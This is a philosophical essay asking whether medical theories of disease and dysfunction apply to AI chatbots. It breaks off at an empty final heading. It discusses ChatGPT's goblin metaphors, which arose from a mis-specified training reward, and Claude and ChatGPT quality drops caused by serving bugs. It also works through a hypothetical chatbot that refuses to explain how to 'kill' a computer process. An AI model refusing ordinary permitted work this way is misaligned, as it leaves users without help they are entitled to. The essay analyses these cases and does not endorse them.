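# Do medical concepts of malfunction apply to misbehaving AI systems?

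## What makes a condition a disease: two theories

People now say that AI systems malfunction when they invent facts, flatter their users or cheat on tasks, but they rarely say what working properly would consist of. Medicine has faced that question for much longer. Philosophers of medicine have argued since the 1970s about what separates a disease from a condition that is merely unusual or unwelcome, and two of them, Christopher Boorse and Jerome Wakefield, have produced definitions exact enough to test on specific cases. Both definitions are about the human body and mind, so applying them to a chatbot extends the theories beyond what either man proposed.

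In one harmless case, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors, starting with a model called GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for the chatbot. The company had unknowingly given especially high scores to answers with creature metaphors. Mentions of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*; the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward for creature metaphors. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that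 in the company's coding tool, the standing instructions for a later model, GPT-5.5, twice banned mentions of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant.

There are three ways to answer whether the chatbot was malfunctioning. It may have had what philosophers call a dysfunction, meaning that some part of it was failing to perform its function. The goblins may instead have been a design feature, meaning that the chatbot's mechanisms were doing what training had shaped them to do, whether or not anybody wanted the result. Or there may have been a mismatch, meaning that an intact mechanism was running in conditions unlike those that had shaped it. The human body has examples of each. A diabetic's pancreas has a dysfunction because it secretes too little insulin. Teething pain is a design feature, since the baby hurts although nothing has gone wrong.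 *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) gives an example of a mismatch, pale skin under the African sun, which is a normal feature that does harm there.

The design answer is the best supported for the goblins, since OpenAI found the reward that produced them. The choice of answer matters in practice because each suggests a different remedy. A broken part needs repair, a system that has faithfully learned the wrong lesson needs a different lesson, and a mismatch may need only a change of surroundings.

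### Boorse's biostatistical theory

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Boorse begins with the medical truism that health is the absence of disease. He points out that this is circular unless one of the two terms is defined independently, so he defines disease. The term has to cover far more than infections. The American Medical Association's nomenclature lists birth defects, broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning as diseases, and if they did not count, a person killed by one of them could still be considered perfectly healthy. Boorse later preferred the term "pathological condition", and Wakefield uses "disorder", but both are trying to define the same broad concept.

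The definition starts from a reference class, the group with which an individual is compared. For Boorse, this is an age group of one sex of a species, such as newborn boys or girls aged seven to nine. Being unable to walk is therefore normal for a baby but not for an adult, and a person does not have night blindness merely because cats see better in the dark. A physiologist averages over the class to get what Boorse calls the species design, a composite portrait of how a typical member's parts work together. Possibly no living frog matches the frog described in textbooks. The portrait is still statistical, and Boorse insists that no moral or aesthetic ideal enters into it. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that he cannot defend the claim that health rests on empirical facts alone.

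For Boorse, the normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution, within the reference class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. He pictures an organism as a hierarchy of goals, with survival and reproduction at the top. Cells make compounds that help muscles contract, and muscle contraction helps the animal catch prey, which helps it survive and reproduce. An effect of a part counts as its function only if it contributes to these top goals. The heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping keeps the animal alive. The contribution must also be typical, which excludes lucky accidents. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and the delay keeps it from being run over by a car, the tail has saved its life, but protection from cars is not a function of squirrel tails.

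Boorse concedes that the goals at the top of the hierarchy are partly indeterminate, which matters more for machines than for animals. The same behaviour can serve the individual, its genes, its species and the ecological balance, and different branches of biology could focus on different ones. He chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks appear to use them. Once someone has chosen the goals, whether a part contributes to them is a matter of fact.

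For Boorse, health is the readiness of every internal part to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency. Boorse wrote "readiness" to cover people like the haemophiliac who never gets cut, who has the disease because his blood would fail to clot if he did. He wrote "at least" so that a long-distance runner's unusually efficient heart would not count as a defect. In symbols that are not Boorse's own, a part is diseased when *e* < *m* − *d*, where *e* is the efficiency with which it performs its function, *m* is the mean efficiency in the reference class, and *d* is how far below the mean the cut-off lies. Boorse admits that *d* is a convention, as any cut-off on a continuous scale must be, but he thinks this rarely matters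 in practice because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Efficiency is how well a part serves the goal, not how active it is, so an overactive thyroid is inefficient because too much hormone serves the body as badly as too little.

The definition concerns only parts, and Boorse illustrates why with two men who cannot lift a heavy weight. One has only ordinary strength. The other was strong until Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, weakened him. They perform identically, and the weakness may trouble them equally. They differ only in their adrenal secretions, which is why only the second man is diseased. If the same reasoning holds for chatbots, even a very bad answer does not establish a dysfunction by itself; somebody has to find the part that underperforms.

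Boorse adds a clause on environmental agents, which he considers more speculative than the rest of his account. Under this clause, a limitation on functional ability caused by such agents is a disease even when everyone in the reference class has it. Without it, lung irritation from polluted air would count as healthy if the pollution affected everyone. The clause does not cover defects that arise from within, so Boorse accepts that there can be no universal genetic disease.

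None of these clauses requires the condition to be bad for anyone, and Boorse thinks that is correct. Being short can harm a person's life more than a minor allergy does, yet doctors classify only the allergy as a disease. Cowpox is a disease even though catching it could save your life in a smallpox epidemic. Diseases can't be defined as whatever doctors treat either, since doctors also prescribe contraceptives and circumcise babies. In his view, the species design explains which conditions count as diseases. Human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C, so a diabetic who injects insulin still has diabetes, while someone who gets enough vitamin C from food does not have scurvy. Boorse applies the same view to livestock. Biology determines what a healthy hen is like, regardless of what the farmer wants from her. A chatbot also has an owner with commercial interests, but it has no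 species biology to define its health independently of those interests.

### Wakefield's harmful-dysfunction analysis

Wakefield's 1992 definition counts a condition as a disease if and only if it meets two criteria. First, an internal mechanism must be unable to perform its natural function, which is an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists and is structured as it is. Second, the condition must harm the person, or deprive them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture. *What We Argue about when We Argue about Disease* (Fagerberg, 2023) compares this definition with its rivals.

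Cooper's *Disease* (2002) traces the history of the notion of function used in the first condition. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is Z when the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. This definition works for the brakes on a bicycle, which a designer put there because they stop the bicycle. It also distinguishes sweating from an accidental soaking with a bucket of water, since both cool a hot person but only sweating is there because it cools.

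Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. Suppose a scientist notices carbon monoxide leaking from a pipe, tries to fix the leak, and falls unconscious from the fumes. The leak persists because it knocked him out, so Wright's formula implies that its function is to knock out scientists. Later writers, including Wakefield, exclude the leak by requiring that natural selection favoured the trait for doing Z. On this view, a trait's selected function is what it did in the past that explains why selection kept it.

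This theory has to specify when the selection that fixes a function took place. Insect wings may have evolved to regulate heat and only later served for flight, so if the original selection fixes the function, a flightless fly has nothing wrong with it. If present selection fixes the function, short-sightedness may cease to be a dysfunction, because people with glasses leave as many children as anyone else. Cooper thinks the recent past is the best choice, but she suspects that a period chosen to give the right answers, such as 2000 BC to AD 1000, would look rather arbitrary in a theory meant to find a natural category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* raises a further worry, that some structures may be by-products that selection never favoured. Such structures have no selected function to fail at, so a condition that depended on one would not strictly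 be an illness.

The harm condition openly brings in values. Wakefield calls the result a hybrid of fact and value. The order of the two is logical rather than chronological, since patients generally notice that they are suffering before anybody knows what has failed. The Encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of a skin condition that leads people in some cultures to worship the sufferer as a god. On Wakefield's terms, the skin fails to the same degree everywhere, but whether the person has a disorder may depend on where he lives. The harm must also fall on the individual who has the condition. This requirement is seldom hard to apply to people, but it is a real obstacle to applying the theory to a chatbot, because a chatbot's faults mostly hurt its users.

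### Two disagreements and a narrowed artery

In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) stresses that he and Boorse agree that a condition is a disorder only if a part has failed, and that whether it has failed is a matter of scientific fact. Neither counts suffering without a failed part as a disorder, so both can criticise psychiatrists for diagnosing ordinary misery. Boorse grants that any theory that requires dysfunction gains nearly all the benefits he claims for his own.

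Boorse and Wakefield disagree about what a function is and whether a disease must involve harm. Boorse defines a part's function as what it typically contributes now, while Wakefield defines it as what selection kept the part for doing. Boorse also considers dysfunction enough for disease, whereas Wakefield requires harm as well. These disagreements are independent, since a philosopher could accept Boorse's account of function and still require harm, or accept Wakefield's without requiring it. It therefore helps to consider the two questions separately when a verdict is in dispute.

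Take a man of forty who feels perfectly well. The coronary arteries, which feed his heart muscle, have narrowed much further than is usual at his age. On Boorse's theory the reasoning goes like this:

1. The reference class is men of about forty.
2. In that class the coronary arteries typically contribute to survival by supplying the heart muscle with blood, at rest and under exertion.
3. This man's arteries are less ready to do so than is typical, by a wide margin.
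4. He therefore has a disease, and how he feels does not come into it.

Boorse defends this verdict by pointing out that the first sign of coronary disease is often a fatal heart attack, and no doctor would describe the victim as a man in perfect health who spontaneously dropped dead. The pathology textbook that Boorse uses treats the condition as a single disease with three stages. It calls the first two subclinical, meaning that they produce nothing a doctor would ordinarily notice.

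Now apply Wakefield's analysis to the same man:

1. Natural selection presumably kept coronary arteries because they supply the heart with blood, so that is their selected function.
2. His arteries are failing at it to a considerable degree, which makes this a dysfunction.
3. So far the failure has cost him nothing that his culture would count as harm.
4. Strictly, then, he has a dysfunction and no disorder.

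Boorse accuses Wakefield of denying, in effect, that people can have subclinical disease. A defender of Wakefield might answer that a high risk of sudden death is already a harm, whether or not the man knows about it, in which case the two theories would again give the same verdict. This dispute is about harm, and the example doesn't show how the theories disagree about functions, because what arteries typically contribute today is also what selection kept them for.

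Wakefield and Boorse disagree about *situs inversus totalis*, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen form a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Uncomplicated cases do the person no harm. The usual arrangement apparently depends on the rotation of certain cilia, which are tiny hair-like structures. Wakefield takes this arrangement to be part of the biological design and infers that the mechanism responsible for it has failed. He concludes that the condition is a dysfunction but not a disorder, because it is harmless. Boorse denies that there is any dysfunction. On his theory, if the reversed arrangement does not reduce anyone's chances of surviving and reproducing, putting the heart on the left is something the cilia usually do, but not a function. He also argues that Wakefield faces a dilemma. If reversal never mattered, selection did not favour the usual arrangement and the cilia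 have no selected function. If it once mattered, Wakefield must credit the cilia with a function that is now of no use to anyone.

Both men conclude that this person has no disease, but they disagree about almost all of the reasoning. Similarly, two people might agree that a chatbot is not malfunctioning, one because no part has failed and the other because the failure does not matter. They would then have different ideas about where to look next.

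Boorse and Wakefield both describe their work as conceptual analysis, which tries to spell out the criteria people already have in mind when they use a word. Boorse defers to pathologists, while Wakefield also considers the intuitions of lay people, arguing that ordinary people understood what water was long before chemists identified it as H2O. Fagerberg finds that neither they nor their rivals work this way in practice. They use "disease", "disorder" and "pathology" interchangeably, and they keep their definitions when competent speakers disagree with them. She argues that this practice makes more sense if pathology is a real kind in the world, like gold, whose underlying nature a theory might get right or wrong.

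This matters for applying the theories to machines. If they only describe how doctors talk, it is unsurprising that they don't mention chatbots, and the omission is not evidence either way. If they describe a real kind, whether an artificial system can belong to it is an open question that neither medical nor engineering usage can settle.

### Disease as a value judgement

Some writers reject the search for dysfunction. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls constructivism, a disease is a harm that people blame on a bodily process because the process causes it, and there is no further fact about whether the process is malfunctioning. History offers many examples that support this view. In the nineteenth century, the physician Samuel Cartwright diagnosed American slaves who ran away with "drapetomania", and Soviet psychiatrists later diagnosed political dissidents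 with "sluggish schizophrenia".

Cooper's own account makes values central without reducing disease to disapproval. She proposes that a disease is a condition that is bad to have, that we consider the sufferer unlucky to have, and that medicine could treat. The first criterion excludes mere differences, the second excludes teething, which is unpleasant but normal, and the third excludes misfortunes such as bankruptcy.

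That last condition raises the main difficulty for the whole approach, which is to explain what makes some misfortunes medical. People judge one another to be badly off for being poor, plain or humourless without thinking that anyone is ill. Treatment by doctors doesn't settle the matter because, as Boorse argued, doctors treat plenty of things that are not diseases. The philosopher John Harris suggested that a disorder is a harmful condition which emergency-room staff would be negligent not to remedy if they could. The Encyclopedia points out that this would oblige them to teach immigrants the local language. Shane Glackin, another defender of the value-based view, replies that the account needs no further condition, since we treat some conditions as medical because that is morally the right way to treat them. His position is consistent, but it doesn't explain the existing list of diseases,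 and Boorse had already complained that accounts of this kind fit whatever list physicians draw up.

The drawback would be even greater for chatbots, because a malfunction would be any unwelcome behaviour that engineers could fix. That would include the goblins, a corrupted file of model weights, and a sound model in the wrong job. The three answers were supposed to distinguish these cases, but this definition would group them together because all of them are unwelcome.

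### How developers make a chat model

Boorse's theory requires facts about what a part typically contributes, and Wakefield's requires facts about how it came to be there. For a chatbot, both depend on how its developers made it. They start with a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. An algorithm corrects the weights slightly after each batch of guesses. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. The developers then fine-tune it on examples of the replies they want, so that it responds like an assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic graders score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more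 frequent. The score, called the reward, is often an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Finally, they deploy the model with standing written instructions, usually with its weights fixed, to users whose requests may be unlike anything in the training. The reward for the Nerdy personality introduced the goblins, which spread when the developers used text written by the models for further fine-tuning. The coding tool's ban on goblins was a line in the written instructions given at deployment and did not change the weights.

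## What the function of a trained model could be

A programmer might ask a chatbot how to "kill" a process, the usual term for forcing a running program to stop, and be told that it cannot help with killing. This is clearly a bad answer, but whether it is a dysfunction depends on what the chatbot's function is. There are four main candidates: what its designers intended, what training rewarded, what training kept and why, and what models of its kind typically do. Doctors seldom face this choice, because a heart has no designer and what natural selection kept hearts for is also what they typically do. In a trained model, all four can differ.

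### What the designers intended

Philosophers usually explain an artefact's function by what its maker intended. A screwdriver is for turning screws because somebody made it for that, even if people also use it to open tins of paint. *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, by Toyoshima and Jansen, discusses a definition by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker that builds on this idea. For Baker, an artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it under the conditions it was designed for and it fails to perform its intended function, provided that function is physically possible. A chatbot that cannot predict next week's lottery numbers is therefore not malfunctioning, even if its makers hoped it could predict them.

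Jansen also distinguishes having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel has a malfunction while it stands in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it. Boorse made a similar point with the haemophiliac who never gets cut. A chatbot that would refuse the programmer's question has that fault even when nobody asks the question.

It is hard to know how many intentions to include in an artefact's function. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) consider a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. They define the camera's function as only the positive effect that using it should bring about, and treat everything else as a constraint on how it does so. If the function included not burning anyone, it would also have to include not producing smoke or foul smells,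 and so on without end. They call it a dysfunction when an artefact does not do its job, or does it worse than it should, and a misfunction when it can do the job but produces an avoidable harmful side effect. A petrol car's exhaust fumes are therefore not a misfunction, at least until comparable cars without fumes are readily available.

### Whether software can fail at its function

Floridi and his colleagues use this distinction to argue that software cannot be dysfunctional. On their definition, an individual artefact is dysfunctional if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as others of its type. If an entire line of pens barely writes, the design is bad, but no single pen is dysfunctional, because each writes as well as that type can.

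A program meant to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, might add them instead because of a slip in the code. Every copy adds correctly and is as reliable as the others, unless its hardware fails, and the mistake is the designer's. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot have a dysfunction. It cannot misfunction either, because there is no normal copy without the side effect. A type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with a possible program that has the same function and lacks the side effect. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever a user switches from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and indents the text, while a rival product does not. They regard even this as a loose use of the term, because the fault always results from an error of design or specification.

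Floridi and his colleagues also discuss a December 2007 upgrade to the online game EVE Online that deleted boot.ini, a file Windows used to start up. Thorsteinsson, who directed the game's software group, reported in *About the boot.ini issue* (2007) that some players' computers could not start afterwards. Floridi and his colleagues consider this a design error, because the game's engineers had used a file name that already belonged to the operating system.

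In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) replied that the 2015 paper's argument rests on two false assumptions. One is complete control, the idea that engineers determine everything a machine does through the software they write. The other is self-containedness, the idea that software is a closed unit whose behaviour does not depend on anyone else's work. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and programs take part in making and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. In a short notice about the paper, de Haas adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it.

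The two assumptions seem even weaker for a chatbot. No engineer wrote a rule linking the word "kill" to refusal, and the chatbot's behavior also depends on its standing instructions and the user's wording. The reply therefore seriously weakens the claim that every fault is a design fault. It weakens the argument about copies less, because that argument depends only on the premise that the copies are alike.

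Primiero, who co-wrote the original argument, has since revised it for systems that learn from data in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025). The paper accepts that the 2015 theory needs to take more account of the people involved, but objects that de Haas and Houkes merely pass the blame to other engineers. In the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes end up faulting Microsoft's engineers for allowing the deletion. Buda, Manganini and Primiero start instead from the fact that a trained model has no functional specification of its own. Somebody states what ordinary software must do before writing the code, whereas the training process derives what a model is to do from examples. They conclude that one should judge the model together with the examples and the program that trained it.

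They then sort the errors of such a system into three groups:

- An error of design lies in the training examples or in the settings of the training program, which may be inconsistent or incomplete.
- An error of prediction is an output that differs from the true answer.
- An error of justification is a correct output produced for a bad reason. One image classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow.

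Prediction errors are unavoidable. If *X* is the input and *Y* the true answer, then *Y* = *F*(*X*) + *ε*, where *F* is the pattern to learn and *ε* is the effect of unmeasured influences. Training only approximates *F*, and even a perfect copy of *F* would miss *ε*. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that anything is broken, just as the two men in Boorse's example who cannot lift the weight need not both be ill.

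### What training rewards and what it keeps

If a model's function comes from training, the reward is the obvious place to look for it, and developers can usually say what they scored and how. But the score is given to a whole answer, whereas Boorse and Wakefield both ask about the functions of parts. Extending Wakefield's analysis to a model therefore requires finding out which parts are there because they raised the score.

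The answer depends on how the algorithm adjusts the weights. Let *w* stand for all the weights and *L*(*w*) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The algorithm calculates the gradient ∇*L*, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, and takes a small step of size *η* the opposite way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η*∇*L*(*w*(old))

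It repeats this for batch after batch, a procedure called gradient descent.

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent typically adjusts a single model that has no offspring. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens training to artificial selection but notes that the changes to the weights, unlike mutations, are not random. Wakefield would have reason to object, since he ties functions to evolution. But the idea of a selected function is broader, since a trait's past effects can explain why it persists even without reproduction, as happens with habits within a single life. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly let both selection and learning give internal states their functions. In a later summary, they require that a state helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction",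 and they count training as one of the processes that can select it.

A subtler objection is that gradient descent responds to what a small change *would* do to the loss, while a selected function depends on what a part actually did. This difference shrinks over many steps, because once a group of weights lowers the loss, changes that damage the group tend to raise the loss, and later steps tend to repair the damage. The group's past contribution then helps explain why it is still there. This explanation fails for weights that make no difference to the loss. They may be left over from an earlier stage of training, in which case, like by-products of evolution, they would have no selected function and so could not fail to perform one.

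Reinforcement learning fits the idea of selection more easily, because the model's different answers to the same question are competing variants, even though they are not organisms. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one that tests best is selecting in the ordinary sense.

Theories that base function on history have the awkward consequence that an exact duplicate without that history has no functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is such a duplicate, physically identical to an ordinary person but without that person's past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats him as a problem for theories that rely only on evolutionary history, and finds a useful response in the work of Nicholas Shea, who relaxes the evolutionary requirement. The AI equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a chatbot's weights exactly.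 It would refuse the programmer's question just as the chatbot did, but none of its parts would have a selected function, so none could be dysfunctional. The parts of an ordinary copy of the chatbot would still have selected functions, because the copy descends from weights that training shaped.

Boorse's theory has no trouble with the random file, since it considers only what parts contribute now. But it needs a goal for them to contribute to, and a model does not survive and reproduce as an animal does. Possible substitutes include low loss, high reward and usefulness to the user, but these conflict. The closest analogue may be commercial success, since companies keep running and copying the models that people pay for. If that were the goal, a habit that kept customers subscribing would be healthy even if it misinformed them.

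Boorse settled the question of function for animals by consulting physiology textbooks. The nearest thing to physiology for models is research on their internal states. One of its best-known subjects is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states that corresponded to the pieces on the board. When they altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the board that the new states represented. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes this as direct evidence that the model uses these states. It is also the kind of evidence Boorse's theory needs, because it shows what a part of the model contributes to its predictions. It does not show whether predicting moves is the model's goal, which has to be decided separately.

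### Functions that concern the world

Philosophers have debated the functions of language models mostly to decide whether the models' states are about anything. Many use teleosemantics, the theory that a state can represent something because it has the function of carrying information about it. The usual example is a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, which is an error only because the frog's visual system has the function of helping it catch flies. Similarly, a chatbot's false statement is a failure of function only if some part of the chatbot has a function that concerns the facts. If its parts have only the function of producing likely text, they fulfill that function even when the likely text is false.

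Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some functions of language models concern the world. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Most of us know of enriched uranium only through other people's words, but our thoughts are still about uranium. An internal state has the function of carrying that information only if it was selected for doing so, and they think fine-tuning can provide this selection. When developers fine-tune a model to give accurate answers, states survive partly because they help it get the facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that training a model to predict text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where it predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

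Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects this use of the theory. Grindrod argues that a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing would presumably still predict the next word very well, so success at prediction does not require a function that concerns the world. Grindrod also argues that fine-tuning is too marginal to provide such a function, since it had long been available and the models' impressive abilities came mainly from pretraining. Grindrod still thinks a chatbot's words have meaning, but that they get it from the public language people share.

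The argument about marginality is weaker than the one about the artificial language. A part's selected function depends on why the part was kept, and a short period of selection can determine that even if it adds little to the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that fine-tuning has since become much more central to what models can do. But if pretraining builds a state for predicting words and fine-tuning then uses it for accuracy, the state has changed its use, as insect wings may have done. Which position this favours depends on whether function is fixed by original selection, which would support Grindrod, or by recent selection, which would support Coelho Mollo and Millière.

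*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, takes a third position. It argues that pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world, because graders can reward only what they think is true. If this is right, a model that repeats a mistake its graders share is performing its function.

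### Copies of the same weights

The last candidate for a model's function is what models typically do, which requires a reference class. The natural choice would be all the running copies of one model, which have the same weights. Boorse's condition for disease, *e* < *m* − *d*, requires a part's efficiency *e* to fall more than *d* below the class average *m*. If every copy is equally efficient, *e* always equals *m*, so the condition can never hold, however badly the copies perform. Floridi and his colleagues reach the same conclusion about software with a separate argument.

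Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy may refuse the programmer while another answers. This does not make either copy abnormal relative to the other, because both have the same probability of refusing. Copies can differ because of their standing instructions or faults in individual machines, but they all share any bad disposition in the weights. Boorse accepted a similar consequence for people when he conceded that there can be no universal genetic disease. That is a marginal case in medicine, because human populations are not made up of clones, but it is the ordinary case for chatbots.

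One could widen the class to include earlier versions of the model or its competitors. This would make comparison possible but less secure, because the members of Boorse's classes share a design, and it is far from clear that chatbots from different companies do. Floridi and colleagues also warn against comparing a broken dart gun with other broken dart guns. When they compare types of software, they avoid this by appealing to a more general specification under which a better version is possible in principle. A trained model has no such specification of its own, so somebody would have to write one, and the model's function would again depend on what people intended.

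### Four verdicts on the refusal

None of these authors discusses the programmer's question, but their theories can be applied to it with a few more assumptions. Suppose the developers wanted their chatbot to refuse help with violence and to answer technical questions. During fine-tuning, graders gave high scores to refusals of violent requests. Almost every training request containing the word "kill" was about harming someone. Engineers later find an internal state that the word activates and that makes a refusal more likely.

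The refusal is a malfunction in Baker's sense when judged by the developers' intentions, because the programmer is competent, the question is ordinary, and answering it is plainly possible. For Floridi and his colleagues, no single copy is dysfunctional, but the model as a type misfunctions if the refusal counts as a side effect of the safety training, because a comparable chatbot could refuse violent requests and still answer this one. The engineers should then look for the fault in the design. In Buda and her colleagues' scheme, the training examples were incomplete.

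The reward is a less definite standard for judging whether the refusal is a malfunction. If the graders gave high marks to any refusal of a request containing a violent word, the refusal is a design feature, and the developers need to change the scoring. If the graders would have marked this refusal down but never saw a case like it, their scores do not determine what the model should have done.

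On the selected-function account, the internal state's function depends on why training kept it. The word and the danger nearly always came together in the training requests, so a state that responded to one also responded to the other. The training history therefore fits two descriptions. The state's function could be to detect dangerous requests, in which case it raised a false alarm, like the frog snapping at dirt, or to detect violent words, in which case it worked correctly. Even a false alarm may be a mismatch rather than a dysfunction, because the state may be intact but facing a kind of request that was rare in training. Engineers could address a mismatch by adding harmless uses of "kill" to the training data, or the programmer could ask how to "stop" the process instead. A dysfunction would be more plausible if an earlier version of the model had distinguished the two uses and later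 training had damaged that ability. Engineers could check this by putting the question to saved copies of the earlier weights.

They could also ask the chatbot for help with a murder without using any violent words. If it complies, its correct refusals of other such requests may have depended on vocabulary alone. Buda and her colleagues would call that an error of justification.

On Boorse's theory, whether the refusal is a dysfunction depends on which systems the chatbot is compared with. The refusal is typical among copies of the same model, so in that comparison it is not a dysfunction. It may be one if the chatbot is compared with competitors that nearly all answer the question, provided that answering serves the chosen goal and the engineers can identify the part that underperforms. If those competitors later became equally cautious, the refusal would no longer be a dysfunction, even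 if this chatbot's weights had not changed.

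## Garbled output

The chatbot that would not explain how to "kill" a process was hard to judge partly because all its copies had the same weights and therefore the same fault. Other faults arise outside the weights. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a developer needs other software and hardware to turn it into answers, which engineers call serving. One program sends the user's request to a server, where chips combine it with the weights and calculate a probability for every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Another program picks one of the probable tokens and adds it to the answer, and the chips calculate the next set of probabilities. If any of this software or hardware goes wrong, the answers can get worse even though the weights haven't changed.

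### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, and in a September postmortem it traced the complaints to three separate infrastructure faults.

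One was a routing error that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The error lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of requests, with the impact growing from 29 August, according to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

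Meanwhile, engineers had misconfigured some servers that ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which caused errors as the models generated tokens. Odd characters and broken code appeared in the answers. The misconfiguration affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault lay in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Chatbots often choose each token from a shortlist of the *k* most probable ones, and an approximate method can draw up this shortlist faster than an exact one. A latent bug made the compiler mistranslate the approximate method, so the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95 percent as the next word after "The capital of France is". If a faulty shortlist leaves out "Paris", the system has to choose among the words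 that share the other 5 percent, even though the model's weights produced the right answer. This bug affected the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's own checks did not catch the faults promptly, and the company credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. The faults overlapped in time and produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of chip, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Rare faults are easy to miss by chance. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, the probability that *n* random test requests all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A hundred tests would miss a fault affecting 1 percent of requests about 37 percent of the time, and even in the worst hour of the routing error, ten tests would have missed it about 17 percent of the time. Even a test that hits the fault may produce a passable answer, which would go unnoticed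 because a chatbot's answers vary anyway.

Anthropic fixed each fault and promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints. In a comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News, quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn said that this missed the point. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of a program against a known correct result. Evaluations usually grade whole answers, which rarely reveal which part of the program has failed.

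### An earlier case and a later one

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering in gibberish. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimisation that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses its tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips, gave incorrect results in certain configurations. The model therefore chose slightly wrong numbers, which produced sentences that made no sense. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI acknowledged the problem that Tuesday evening and declared it resolved late the next morning.

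A comparable report from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and here the answers became worse without becoming gibberish. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. Users said they would rather wait, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
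- On 26 March it introduced a way to save computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the old reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude went on working with less and less record of why it had done anything. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
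- On 16 April it added an instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the bug in the second change. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact version that customers use.

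### What counts as broken

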